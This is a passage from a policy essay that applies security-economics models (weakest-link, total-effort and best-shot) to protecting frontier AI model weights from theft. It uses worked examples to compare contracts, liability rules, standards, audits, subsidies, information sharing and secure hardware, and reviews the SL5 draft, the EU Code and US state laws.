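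Nevo suggests a way to postpone much of this burden. The United States would develop the tools for SL5 now, with government support, and use them only if models became important enough to national security. Developing the tools would not in itself slow AI research. A small secure facility could also house a model that turned out to be critical only after training. But it could not protect copies that had already been stolen, so the plan depends on somebody recognising the danger before a theft.

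## Contracts, liability, standards and audits: raising the lowest level of effort

Even an SL5 data centre would not protect a copy of the weights held by a supplier with poor security. Under the weakest-link rule, security improves only if the party making the least effort does more. Others can pay that party to do more, make it liable for a theft, or hold it to a minimum standard and check that it complies.

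### Paying the supplier to do more

In the lab-and-supplier example, the lab gains 20 if the weights stay safe, the supplier gains 2, and each unit of effort costs either of them 1. The supplier stops at 0.69 units of effort, so the weights have only a 50% chance of staying safe, however much effort the lab is willing to make.

Suppose the lab offers to pay both parties' security costs in return for choosing the level. Each unit of security now costs the lab 2, so it raises the level until 20 × e^(−x) = 2, which gives an effort of ln 10, or 2.30, each. The chance of staying secure rises to 0.90, and the lab's payoff rises from 9.3 to 13.4, even though it pays for both. The pair's joint optimum is slightly higher, at 2.40 each and a 0.91 chance of staying secure, because it includes the supplier's stake of 2, which the lab ignores.

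The lab could do better still by paying a fixed fee of 0.89 if the supplier makes an effort of 2.40. The supplier would be exactly as well off as before, and the lab would be left with 14.9.

| Arrangement | Lab's effort | Supplier's effort | P | Lab's payoff | Supplier's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 9.3 | 0.31 |
| Lab pays both parties' costs | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 13.4 | 1.80 |
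| Lab pays a fee of 0.89 for an effort of 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.91 | 14.9 | 0.31 |
| Lab pays both parties' costs, but the supplier cheats | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 5.4 | 2.61 |

The main obstacle, shown in the last row, is that the lab may not be able to see what the supplier does. The supplier can then take 2.30 for security, spend 0.69 and keep the rest, which leaves the lab worse off than with no contract. Occasional inspections can deter this. Cheating gains the supplier 0.81, so if the lab can reclaim the whole 2.30 whenever it catches the supplier, a 35% chance of an inspection is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

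The contract could instead make the supplier pay damages after a theft, which requires no inspections. With damages of 9, the supplier would lose 11 from a theft instead of 2, and the lab, which would receive the 9, would lose 11 instead of 20. Each would then have reason to raise its effort to as much as 2.40. But a supplier can't pay more than it has. If it went bankrupt after paying 3, it would act as though it had only 5 to lose and stop at 1.61, for a P of 0.80. Damages also depend on the lab discovering the theft and proving where it happened. If the lab could do that only half the time, the damages would have to be 18 to have the same effect.

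### Subcontractors and cloud providers

A contract with a supplier does not bind the supplier's own contractors. Suppose the supplier gives a copy of the weights to a subcontractor that has a stake of 1.5 and makes an effort of 0.41. Security (P) then falls to 0.33, even if the lab has paid the supplier to make an effort of 2.40. Paying all three parties' costs would raise P to 0.85 and leave the lab with 11.3, so each additional holder of the weights makes the contract less attractive.

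In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues tell labs to have suppliers pass security requirements down to their subcontractors, and to investigate companies two or three steps away from the lab. That works only where a contract covers every step, and a company that downloads free software usually has nobody it can hold to a security clause. The attackers who reached Mercor in March came through LiteLLM, a free library, which they had reached through a security scanner.

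Cloud providers pose a different problem because many have more bargaining power than their customers. In theory, this affects only how they split the gain. The lab and the supplier together gain 5.6 by raising effort from 0.69 to 2.40, and a strong provider could demand most of that and still make the effort. In practice, a provider with thousands of customers may insist on its standard terms and refuse both inspections and large damages. The lab then can't tell what it is paying for and, while AI chips are scarce, can't easily switch providers. Labs that share a provider may also each wait for another to pay for improvements.

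The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises auditors in its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* to confirm that a customer's contracts let it audit its vendors and that its policies state which security tasks the cloud provider is responsible for. This is useful advice on what to ask for, but it does not give customers the power to make vendors agree.

Labs also have to negotiate early with chip makers. Thiergart and colleagues want purchase contracts to specify features such as memory that the host computer cannot read, but a manufacturer has to build these in before it finalises the design, years before the chips go on sale.

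### Strict liability under total effort

Courts and governments can change a party's incentives without its agreement. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm from a failure no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers sufficient, a level called the due-care standard. Varian showed that the better rule depends on how the parties' efforts combine.

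Take total effort first, and let party 1 be the one with the lower cost per unit. If the system fails, party 1 pays a fine equal to party 2's loss, v₂. Its expected payoff is then

v₁P(x₁ + x₂) − v₂[1 − P(x₁ + x₂)] − c₁x₁

Varian's paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward party 1 for a failure. This appears to be a slip, because the next line of the derivation follows only from the minus sign. Party 1 adds effort until a little more of it is worth what it costs, which happens when

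(v₁ + v₂)P′ = c₁

where P′ is the increase in P from a small extra unit of effort. This is also the condition for the social optimum. The fine has made party 1 count the other party's loss as its own, and since it is the cheaper of the two, it is also the one that ought to do the work.

In the earlier variation on the example, the lab made all the effort at a cost of 1 per unit, although the supplier could have made it for 0.5. A fine of 20 on the supplier would correct this. The supplier would then make an effort of 3.78, the lab would make none, and P would rise from 0.95 to 0.977.

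The result is the same if the supplier pays the 20 to the lab as damages. The lab then receives 20 whether or not a theft occurs, so it makes no effort, which is the optimal amount for it. Varian warns that damages must not be too large. If the supplier had to pay 30 for a loss of 20, the lab would gain 10 whenever somebody stole its weights.

### Why a weakest link needs a due-care standard

When security depends on the weakest link, fully compensating the lab for theft can lead both parties to stop protecting the weights. Suppose each party again pays 1 per unit of effort and the supplier owes the lab 20 after any theft. The lab is fully compensated, so it makes no effort. Because security equals the lower of the two efforts, the supplier's effort would then achieve nothing, so the supplier makes none either and theft becomes certain.

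Damages of 9, as in the contract, would avoid this because they leave the lab with a loss of its own. But a court that awards damages normally tries to cover the victim's whole loss. Varian therefore concludes that weakest link generally requires a negligence rule. The court sets the due-care standard at the social optimum, x*, and a party that falls short pays the other's loss if the system fails. Suppose party 2 meets the standard and party 1 is considering an effort x₁ below it. Party 1's expected payoff is

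v₁P(x₁) − v₂[1 − P(x₁)] − c₁x₁

Here too the printed version adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. Each small increase in party 1's effort changes this payoff by (v₁ + v₂)P′(x₁) − c₁ per unit. At the optimum, (v₁ + v₂)P′(x*) equals c₁ + c₂, because security improves only if both parties raise their effort. Below the optimum, P′ is larger, so party 1's net gain from another unit is more than c₂, and it raises its effort until it reaches the standard. It has no reason to exceed the standard, since extra effort by one party alone adds no security.

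In the example, the standard is 2.40. A supplier that meets it expects a payoff of −0.58, while any lower effort leaves the supplier with −2.40 or worse. The lab also complies, because a supplier that has met the standard owes the lab nothing, so the lab would bear its own loss.

The liability rule raises security without any payment, but it makes the supplier worse off than before, when its payoff was 0.31. The supplier might give up the work unless the lab paid it another 0.89, the same as the fee in the contract. Liability would therefore not spare the lab the cost of a careful supplier, but it would give the supplier a reason to keep its promise.

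Varian notes that many other equilibria remain under weakest link, and values the standard partly because it lets both parties know what level of effort to expect from each other. But whether those equilibria remain depends on whether a careless party has to pay when the other was careless too. If it does, a supplier making no effort would owe 20 for certain and could avoid this by spending 2.40. It would meet the standard whatever the lab did, and the low equilibria in this example would disappear. If courts refuse damages to a party that was itself careless, neither would owe the other anything, and both could remain at zero effort.

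A due-care standard also works better when suppliers have little money or thefts stay hidden. A supplier that can pay only 3 would stop at 1.61 under the contract's damages, but under the negligence rule it does slightly better by complying, because a supplier that meets the standard owes nothing. A supplier that can pay the full 20 would comply as long as the lab could discover and prove about one theft in seven.

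Counting 200 of harm to outsiders raises the optimal standard to 4.71. But a supplier liable only for the lab's loss would then do better to stop at 3.09 and risk having to pay.

Courts also have to judge how careful a company was. This may be possible after a breach, since LiteLLM's founders listed three specific lapses in their own release system. But courts lack an agreed level of due care for model weights, which a published standard could supply.

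### A minimum standard for one party or for all

A minimum standard works like the due-care rule, except that the government or a customer can enforce it before anything goes wrong. It suits weakest-link problems because it raises the lowest efforts, which determine security. Requiring both the lab and the supplier to reach an effort level of 2.40 gives the optimal P of 0.91.

If only the lab has to meet the minimum, the supplier's effort stays at 0.69 and P stays at 0.50, while the lab's payoff falls from 9.3 to 7.6. Under total effort, even a minimum for everyone can fail to raise P. If each party had to make an effort of at least 1, the supplier would provide 1, the lab would cut back from 3.00 to 2.00, and P would remain 0.95.

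So it matters whom each standard binds. The table's answers come from the texts of the standards and laws where these are available.

| Standard or law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Are suppliers and cloud providers covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Standard, version 0.1 | Voluntary draft | Labs that adopt it | Through their contracts with labs |
| NIST's control overlays | In preparation | Nobody yet | Possibly, as users or developers of AI |
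| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of complying with binding duties | Developers that sign it | Not directly |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Developers | No, unless they train frontier models themselves |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Mostly in force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Developers | No, but auditors look at how developers control contractors |

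### Voluntary standards: the SL5 draft and NIST's overlays

The SL5 Standard comes closest to treating suppliers as part of the system. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay, a set of additions and adjustments to the catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. A lab that adopts it must keep an inventory of its suppliers, rank them by how critical they are, and continuously assess all of them against the same criteria. The lab must also test a sample of its AI chips before accepting them. Outside developers who work on critical parts go through the same five-level vetting as the lab's own staff, with each person's level based on what they can access.

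None of this is compulsory. The task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and hopes to make that possible by 2028 or 2029. Security officers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud company Fluidstack contributed to the draft, but it does not commit their employers to anything.

NIST is preparing its own overlays. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, its project page, lists five planned sets, one for developers and four for organisations that adapt or use AI. The title follows a September 2026 executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The project covers model weights among other components. By late October, however, NIST had listed only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, so a lab guarding a frontier model had nothing yet to follow.

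Some cloud providers already have to meet related requirements. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government agencies, includes NIST's supply-chain controls in its baselines, according to FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk Management*. This gives a provider that sells to the government a reason to check its own suppliers, but the provider might still keep a lab's weights in a part of its business that FedRAMP has not approved.

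### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice is an optional way to meet them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers can also show compliance by other means, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's security chapter was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties, according to a document on the same site.

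ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the Code requires a developer to protect each model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against theft throughout the model's life. The duty ends only when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The developer chooses a Security Goal, which sets out the attackers it intends to stop, and takes measures to match. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protection against insiders among these measures.

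The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also requires the developer to report to the EU's AI Office, by the time a model goes on the market, on how its security measures meet the goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's 2024 study. A developer that departs from the Code's own list of measures must justify its alternative. The report must include any available reviews by outside security firms, and the developer may withhold details only where national security law requires it.

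A cloud provider that stores the weights has no duty of its own under the Code. But the developer's duty lasts for the model's whole life, so a poorly secured copy at the provider is arguably the developer's failure. That gives the developer a reason to demand better security in its contracts. A law that binds only the developer can therefore help with a weakest link elsewhere, if it makes the developer responsible for every copy, including those held off its premises.

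### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws are similar and do less about copies held elsewhere. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not define "unreleased", but the term presumably covers the weights of a model that customers can use only through an interface, since the developer has released access but not the weights.

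The law requires a company to describe its protection but sets no minimum. Because the penalty applies to breaking the company's own framework, a company can gain an advantage over a stricter rival by promising little. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the act, uses almost the same definitions and framework duties and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that only hosts or uses other companies' models is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Google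 and other cloud companies that also train frontier models are frontier developers, but the framework duty applies to their own models, not to a customer's weights on their servers.

A clause in the New York law preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe. That could be reasonable if a cloud provider had been careless, but the law imposes no security duty on the provider. None of the three laws lets private parties sue over violations, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But they leave other legal remedies intact, so a lab or an injured outsider could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

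All three laws also have a reporting gap, because they count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or another listed harm, such as a catastrophe. A lab that discovered a state had quietly copied its model might therefore have no duty under these provisions to tell anyone. If the lab said nothing, other holders would learn nothing from the theft, and a supplier's carelessness might never come to light.

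Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring outside audits, a difference Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as notable. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from companies vouching for themselves to independent verification.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, which would help with publications like Anthropic's August risk report. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including the senior staff responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors carry them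 out.

This is the closest any of the state laws comes to covering suppliers. An auditor might ask how a lab knows that its data contractors follow its rules, but the law does not require the auditor to visit the contractors, and it does not mention cloud providers' own security.

### Do audits measure security or paperwork?

Critics of checklists argue that they reward companies for having the right documents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* partly supports this criticism, because its first step in auditing a company's assurance policy is to confirm that written policies exist and carry version numbers, a test that a careless company could quickly pass.

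A deeper problem with the Illinois audit is that it tests whether a developer has kept to its own framework, so a vague framework is easy to satisfy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. According to the paper, it is also legally unclear what would count as a violation under California's law. Low scores do not prove poor security, because a company may do more than it writes down, but they mean an auditor has little to check.

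The objection is weaker against specific technical requirements. An auditor who looked at LiteLLM's release system before the March attack could have found all three of its lapses. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers* cover how well a provider separates its customers from one another and controls who can log in. Auditors can test both of these as well as read about them.

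The value of an audit depends on how well it separates careful suppliers from careless ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30% of suppliers are careless, and an audit passes 95% of careful suppliers and 60% of careless ones. Of the suppliers that pass, about 21% would be careless. If the audit passed only 10% of careless suppliers, that share would fall to about 4%.

In the earlier example of ten parties that can expose one another, each needed to be about 94% confident in every other party before investing was worthwhile. Only the stricter audit would give them that confidence. A good audit can raise security even at companies that were never careless, by giving them reason to trust the others.

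Auditors add a small risk, because a spy could bribe someone who has inspected a lab's defences. The Illinois law lets developers restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to work on site. Publishing detailed results could also show attackers which lab is easiest to steal from, which is a good reason to allow redactions.

### Is one standard for everyone unfair to small suppliers?

A security team that a large cloud provider can easily afford could bankrupt a contractor with ten employees. The usual response is to require less of small companies. The EU Code lets smaller developers give less detail in their reports, and the American laws exempt developers with revenue below $500 million from publishing a framework.

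In a weakest-link problem, setting a lower standard for a small holder wastes the others' extra effort, because a thief can copy the same weights from the small holder instead. High costs justify lowering the standard for everyone. For example, if effort costs the supplier 3 per unit instead of 1, the optimal effort for both parties falls from 2.40 to 1.70. Their combined payoff is then 11.2, compared with 10.4 if the standard stays at 2.40.

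That is still far better than having no standard. This supplier has a stake of only 2, so without one it would make no effort and the weights would certainly be stolen. But the lab would have to pay the supplier at least 5.4 to accept a standard of 2.40, and at that price it might prefer not to share the weights with the supplier.

The objection does hold against a standard that ignores what a supplier can access. A data contractor that never touches the weights should not have to protect its offices as though it did. Requirements that depend on access, like the vetting levels in the SL5 draft, would leave most small suppliers with modest duties. If somebody checked what each supplier's passwords could open, stricter requirements would also apply to the exceptions, such as a contractor whose password happens to open a storage account that holds weights.

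### Can an audit show that a system would resist a state?

Auditors can show that a system is weak by breaking into it, as the researchers who reached OpenAI's private code did in September. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the system is strong. A team with a 25% chance of success on each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. A state could also try more often, with better tools. No auditor can imitate the attackers that SL5 should stop, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

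Methods for testing at this level hardly exist. *AI Security Priorities* ranks protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the field's most important tasks. It ranks specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which friendly hackers attack a system, second among the most cost-effective. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells both services. MultiState estimates that Illinois's timetable leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

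Some defences against states are easy to check. An auditor can measure how much data a hardware limit lets out of a data centre in a day, and the result is the same whoever the attacker is. Testing a sample of chips can show whether they reject unsigned software, although it may miss a well-hidden backdoor. Vetting people is harder, and Thiergart and colleagues consider private background checks inherently limited. They say that companies may need help from governments, which can search records that a lab or its auditor cannot.

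An audit against SL2 or SL3 is more informative than one against SL5, because testers can largely reproduce the methods criminals use, and an ordinary inspection would reveal where many careless suppliers fall short. When the attacker is a state, a supplier's clean audit mainly shows that the easiest ways in are closed.

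## Subsidies, shared services and fewer holders

Private auditors cannot imitate a state's attackers, but a lab's own government employs people who can. If it lent them to one lab, it could lend them to the others too. Some security work, including this, needs to be done well only once for everyone to use the result. Requiring every lab and supplier to do such work separately would waste money, so this work needs different policies from the standards and liability rules that suit weakest-link problems.

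### Best shot: paying once for what everyone can use

Suppose five labs would each gain 4 from a tamper-resistant chip design that costs 10 to develop. No lab would pay 10 to gain 4, although the five together would gain 20. If the design cost 3, it would be worth paying for alone, but each lab would prefer that another paid. They might all wait, or they might each develop their own version and spend 15 in total, whereas a single provider serving all five would spend 3.

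Sometimes more than one attempt is worthwhile. If each attempt cost 3 and had a 50% chance of success, a second would raise the chance of a gain of 20 by 25 percentage points, so it would be worth 5. A third would be worth only 2.5, less than its cost, so a public funder should back two teams.

Nevo proposes that the US government become this kind of provider. Two of its research funders, NSF and DARPA, would work with AI and chip companies on hardware that resists physical attack. The government would also release some of its own anti-tamper technology, which it has been reluctant to share. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and deception. Intelligence agencies would warn companies about planned thefts.

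These services differ in how easily their benefits spread. A warning written for one lab can be sent to ten with little extra work, but Nevo wants to share classified information by speeding up security clearances for key staff. Employees of a small data contractor are unlikely to get these clearances, so warnings may not reach the weakest holders unless the agencies also write unclassified versions. A red team's findings help a lab only if it fixes the flaws, so Nevo would require labs to fix them quickly.

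The secure data centre combines two kinds of good. Nevo would start with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that run finished models but do not train them. The lessons from a pilot would be a best-shot good, because every later builder could use them. The full-scale centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and would protect only the copies of the weights inside them. The government would own these centres, and public-private partnerships would run them, as with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

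A government can also make theft less attractive everywhere by threatening to punish it. In the earlier example of rival labs, A and B had to spend a total of 18 to deter a thief who valued the weights at 20. An expected penalty of 10 would deter the same thief without either lab spending anything, and it would not divert the thief to another lab. But if the government could identify the culprit only half the time, the actual penalty would have to be 20. *AI Security Priorities* notes that the United States can usually identify who is behind a major attack but finds it harder to prove this in public.

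### How the field-wide agenda chose its priorities

Researchers at RAND, Irregular and other organisations built *AI Security Priorities* on the opinions of a little over 20 experts. Fourteen of them attended a workshop and rated projects for importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, then averaged them. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take. The cost-effectiveness score is

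importance / (effort × (number of existing projects + 1))

The table gives the scores of the priorities most relevant to weights.

| Priority | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.9 | 0.18 |
| Sharing government intelligence with labs | 46.8 | 0.14 |
| Confidential computing | 42.7 | 0.02 |
| Public-private partnerships for large security investments | 38.5 | 0.17 |
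| Methods for auditing AI companies | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| Tamper-resistant module for weights | 35.5 | 0.03 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.0 | 1.27 |
| Online hub of security resources | 8.8 | 2.29 |

The order of the top ten projects by importance means little. If one of the 14 raters switched from a 4 to a 5, a project's score would rise by 6.4 points, because a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. The top ten scores are within 12 points of each other, and each has a sampling error of at least 11 points. The list is better evidence of which of the 68 projects experts take seriously than of which should come first.

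Dividing by the number of existing projects suits best-shot work, because another chip design adds little if someone else's succeeds. It works badly for weakest-link work, because protecting a tenth holder's copy is no less useful when nine other holders try to protect theirs.

The agenda discloses that several of its recommendations, including those on red-teaming, auditing and partnerships, match services that Irregular sells. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop, and two of the authors co-founded the company and own shares in it. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND gave independent reviewers this disclosure and asked them to look for bias.

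The conflict of interest matters because auditing and red-teaming have the second- and third-highest scores for cost-effectiveness. (The published top ten for cost-effectiveness omits auditing because it is already on the list for importance.) Reviewers could check the reasoning, but they could not change who had attended the workshop. However, according to the agenda, government red teams can do better assessments than commercial ones, a claim that does not help Irregular sell its services.

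It estimates that labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need government help. Thiergart's task force hopes to reach SL5 sooner, in 2028 or 2029. If the December reviews are right, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet reached even SL3 with private money.

### Total effort: sharing what each company knows

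Each company sees only some flaws and attacks, so each report adds to what the companies know collectively. Suppose a company would lose 1 unit in staff time, legal risk and embarrassment by sharing a report, and each of nine others would gain 0.5 units. The others would gain 4.5 units in total, but the company stays quiet because it would gain nothing in return.

The Atlantic Council found that the large cloud providers run separate, voluntary programmes that pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. Google's paid out about $3.6 million in a year. The programmes have different rules, and the providers have no duty to publish what they learn. In 2024, Microsoft and Google promised to issue public identifiers for critical flaws in their cloud services, but they decide for themselves which flaws are critical.

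One remedy is to share reports only with companies that contribute their own. A company in the example would then lose 1 by contributing and gain access to nine reports worth 4.5. The Atlantic Council wants the US government to set up an information-sharing centre for AI, like those that already exist in finance and energy. *AI Security Priorities* suggests membership fees and reporting duties to discourage free riding. The centre would itself need strong protection, because a thief could use its files to find weak points.

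Legal protection makes reporting less risky for companies. A US law from 2015 shields them from liability and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

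Business groups want Congress to add a ten-year renewal of the information-sharing law to the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A lab's lawyers have little reason to approve a permanent arrangement with rivals when the legal protection for it may expire within days.

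### Taxes and subsidies, and why parties stay out

Subsidies can correct the other failure under total effort, in which the wrong party does the work. In the earlier variation, the supplier could provide security for 0.5 per unit but left it to the lab, which paid 1 per unit. A subsidy covering 91% of the supplier's costs would lead it to make the optimal effort of 3.78, and the lab would stop providing security.

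A regulator would normally need to know everyone's costs and losses to set that figure. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) presents a scheme that works without this information. Each party proposes an effort level and a price for every party. The regulator averages the proposed efforts and charges parties extra if their proposals disagree. In equilibrium, they all propose the social optimum, and each pays for the others' efforts according to what those efforts are worth to it. The payments and rewards sum to zero.

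Under this scheme, the lab would pay the supplier 1.72, which equals the 91% subsidy. The lab's payoff would rise from 16.0 to 17.8, but the supplier would refuse to join because its payoff would fall from the 1.90 it gets by free riding to 1.78. With only two parties, the lab could easily fix this by paying another 0.12, and it would still gain.

Naghizadeh and Liu illustrate the refusal with an example that doesn't quite work. It requires a cost per unit of effort so high that the party would make no effort on its own, and their formula then gives that party a negative effort. Their conclusion still holds because a party can also leave to free ride on those who stay.

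Larger groups are harder to hold together. Suppose ten parties each gain 20 from staying secure and pay 1 per unit of effort. With no scheme, one party contributes 3.00 units of effort and the other nine free ride, each with a payoff of 19.0. A scheme that raised total effort to the optimal 5.30 and split the cost equally would give everyone 19.4. But if one party left, the other nine would still find a total effort of 5.19 worthwhile, and the party that left would get 19.9 without contributing. To keep all ten from leaving, an outsider would have to contribute about 5.2, nearly the whole cost of security.

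In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, the same two researchers prove that no system of taxes and rewards can guarantee optimal effort, voluntary participation and a balanced budget in every case. This is because nobody can stop a party that leaves from benefiting from the others' security, whereas an information-sharing centre can stop sending reports to a member that leaves.

One of their two proofs uses a rule close to weakest link, but the difficulty fades as the rule approaches pure weakest link. They approximate the lowest effort with a formula that gets closer as a parameter, ρ, rises. By their condition, the scheme fails for groups of ten or more when ρ is 5, but only for groups of 44 or more when ρ is 10. Under weakest link, a party that leaves and cuts its effort also lowers its own security, so it has less to gain by leaving. Voluntary schemes are therefore more promising for holders of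 the same weights than for companies that share a layer of defence.

Governments can also pressure companies to join. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest requiring it of any company that wants government business, which would reach large cloud providers more easily than small contractors. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) studies compulsory charges in very large networks. Under its assumptions, if each party's costs reflect the harm its carelessness does to others, the only equilibrium is the social optimum.

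Another option is for everyone to hire the same security company, which would take all its clients' losses into account. But La cites research showing that parties choose to do this only when there are few of them. There might be few enough leading labs for this to work, but there are too many suppliers.

### Turning holders into parties that cannot leak

Contracts, taxes and standards are meant to make a holder more careful. A lab can sometimes make that care unnecessary. In the original weakest-link example, the lab's payoff is 9.3 at the best equilibrium without a contract and 14.9 with the best contract. If the supplier had no copy, the lab could protect the weights alone and get 16.0. Doing without the supplier's copy is therefore worth up to 6.7 to a lab that cannot enforce a contract, but only 1.1 to one that can.

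The simplest way to reduce the risk of theft is to keep fewer copies. In the earlier example of ten independent holders, cutting the number to three would lower the chance of at least one theft in a year from 18% to 6%. This would not make the remaining three more secure, or protect a checkpoint that everyone has forgotten. A lab also needs enough sites to serve its customers.

Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in a chip's memory, so a lab can keep using the same sites while reducing what their operators can see. Before the lab releases the decryption key, the chip sends a signed message showing that it is genuine and running approved software, a step called attestation. The large cloud providers and chip makers now offer versions of confidential computing, and *AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for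 serving models.

The agenda also describes remaining weaknesses. Even the most advanced versions depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can reveal the weights. Chip makers control the keys by default, so the lab trusts the manufacturer instead of its cloud provider. Most of the work covers finished models, which leaves the checkpoints and code used in training less protected.

A proposed device called a secure weight module would go further by storing the weights and doing all the calculations inside a sealed, tamper-resistant case. It would have no operating system or general-purpose commands, which would leave far less software to attack. Its memory for weights could be written only once, and a separate monitor would watch for invalid operations.

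Nobody has built the complete module, and it is probably several years from production. Firms estimate that tamper resistance against states will take between 18 months and four years to develop. The module would protect only copies loaded into it, and attackers could still gain access through whoever controlled its keys or updates.

Neither technology prevents distillation, since a sealed model still has to answer questions. A module could return only the most likely words, add a little noise, or watch for suspicious query patterns, but the agenda describes preventing distillation as an unsolved problem for many uses. Thieves who could no longer copy the weights would have more reason to imitate the model.

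Suppose nine of the ten holders adopt confidential computing and each one's risk of theft falls from 2% to 0.2%. The tenth, a training cluster, stays at 2%. If the technology also has a 3% chance each year of a flaw that exposes every protected copy, the chance of at least one theft falls from 18% to 6.6%. That is a large improvement, but the chance would be under 4% without the shared flaw. The lab's next investment should probably go into examining the technology rather than making the nine operators more careful.

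### The costs of concentration and public money

A single strong site has the same weakness as a shared chip. Suppose five labs each have a 4% annual risk of theft at their own sites and could move their models into one government facility with a 1% annual risk. The expected number of stolen models would fall from 0.2 to 0.05 a year, but the chance of all five being stolen in the same year would rise from about one in ten million to 1%. A fire, a power failure or sabotage could also stop all five models together. Encrypted backups could prevent the permanent loss of the models but would not keep them available to customers.

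Dependence on suppliers grows too. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and fewer still could make a module that resists attacks by states. Nevo proposes that the government map these dependencies, look for alternative suppliers and perhaps stockpile critical components, as it does with oil. A stockpile would protect against a shortage, but not against a backdoor hidden in the stockpiled parts.

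Public money can also replace private money. When security depends on total effort, the lab would cut its own effort by whatever the government contributed, so the government has to provide more than 3.00 before security improves. If it provided the 5.40 that is optimal when outsiders stand to lose 200, the public would be safer, but the lab would make no effort and taxpayers would pay for all of the security.

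In the weakest-link case, the same money can have the opposite effect. If the government covered 90% of the supplier's costs, the supplier would be willing to raise its effort from 0.69 to 3.00, and the lab would have reason to match it. Public spending of 2.70 would lead the lab to spend another 2.30, and the chance of staying secure would rise from 0.50 to 0.95. Funding only the lab would achieve nothing, although it is easier to win support for funding a famous lab than an obscure contractor. As with any subsidy, someone would have to check that the supplier spent the money on security.

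The table matches instruments to structures. The matches follow from the models and have not been tested on the protection of weights.

| Structure | What goes wrong | Instrument that suits it | Instrument that would misfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort: layers around one copy, reports of flaws | Free riding, sometimes with the costlier party doing the work | Subsidies for the cheapest party, and sharing only with those who contribute | A small public contribution, which the lab offsets by doing less |
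| Best shot: hardware research, elite red teams | Everyone waits, or several parties pay for the same work | One well-funded provider, or two if success is uncertain | A rule that every company must do the work itself |
| Weakest link, where each party would invest if the others did | Coordination failure | Credible audits, and a modest reward that everyone knows about | More spending by the most careful party |
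| Weakest link, where one party has much less at stake | The others cannot make up for its low effort | A due-care standard, a contract or a subsidy for that party | A subsidy for the lab alone, or full damages without a standard of care |
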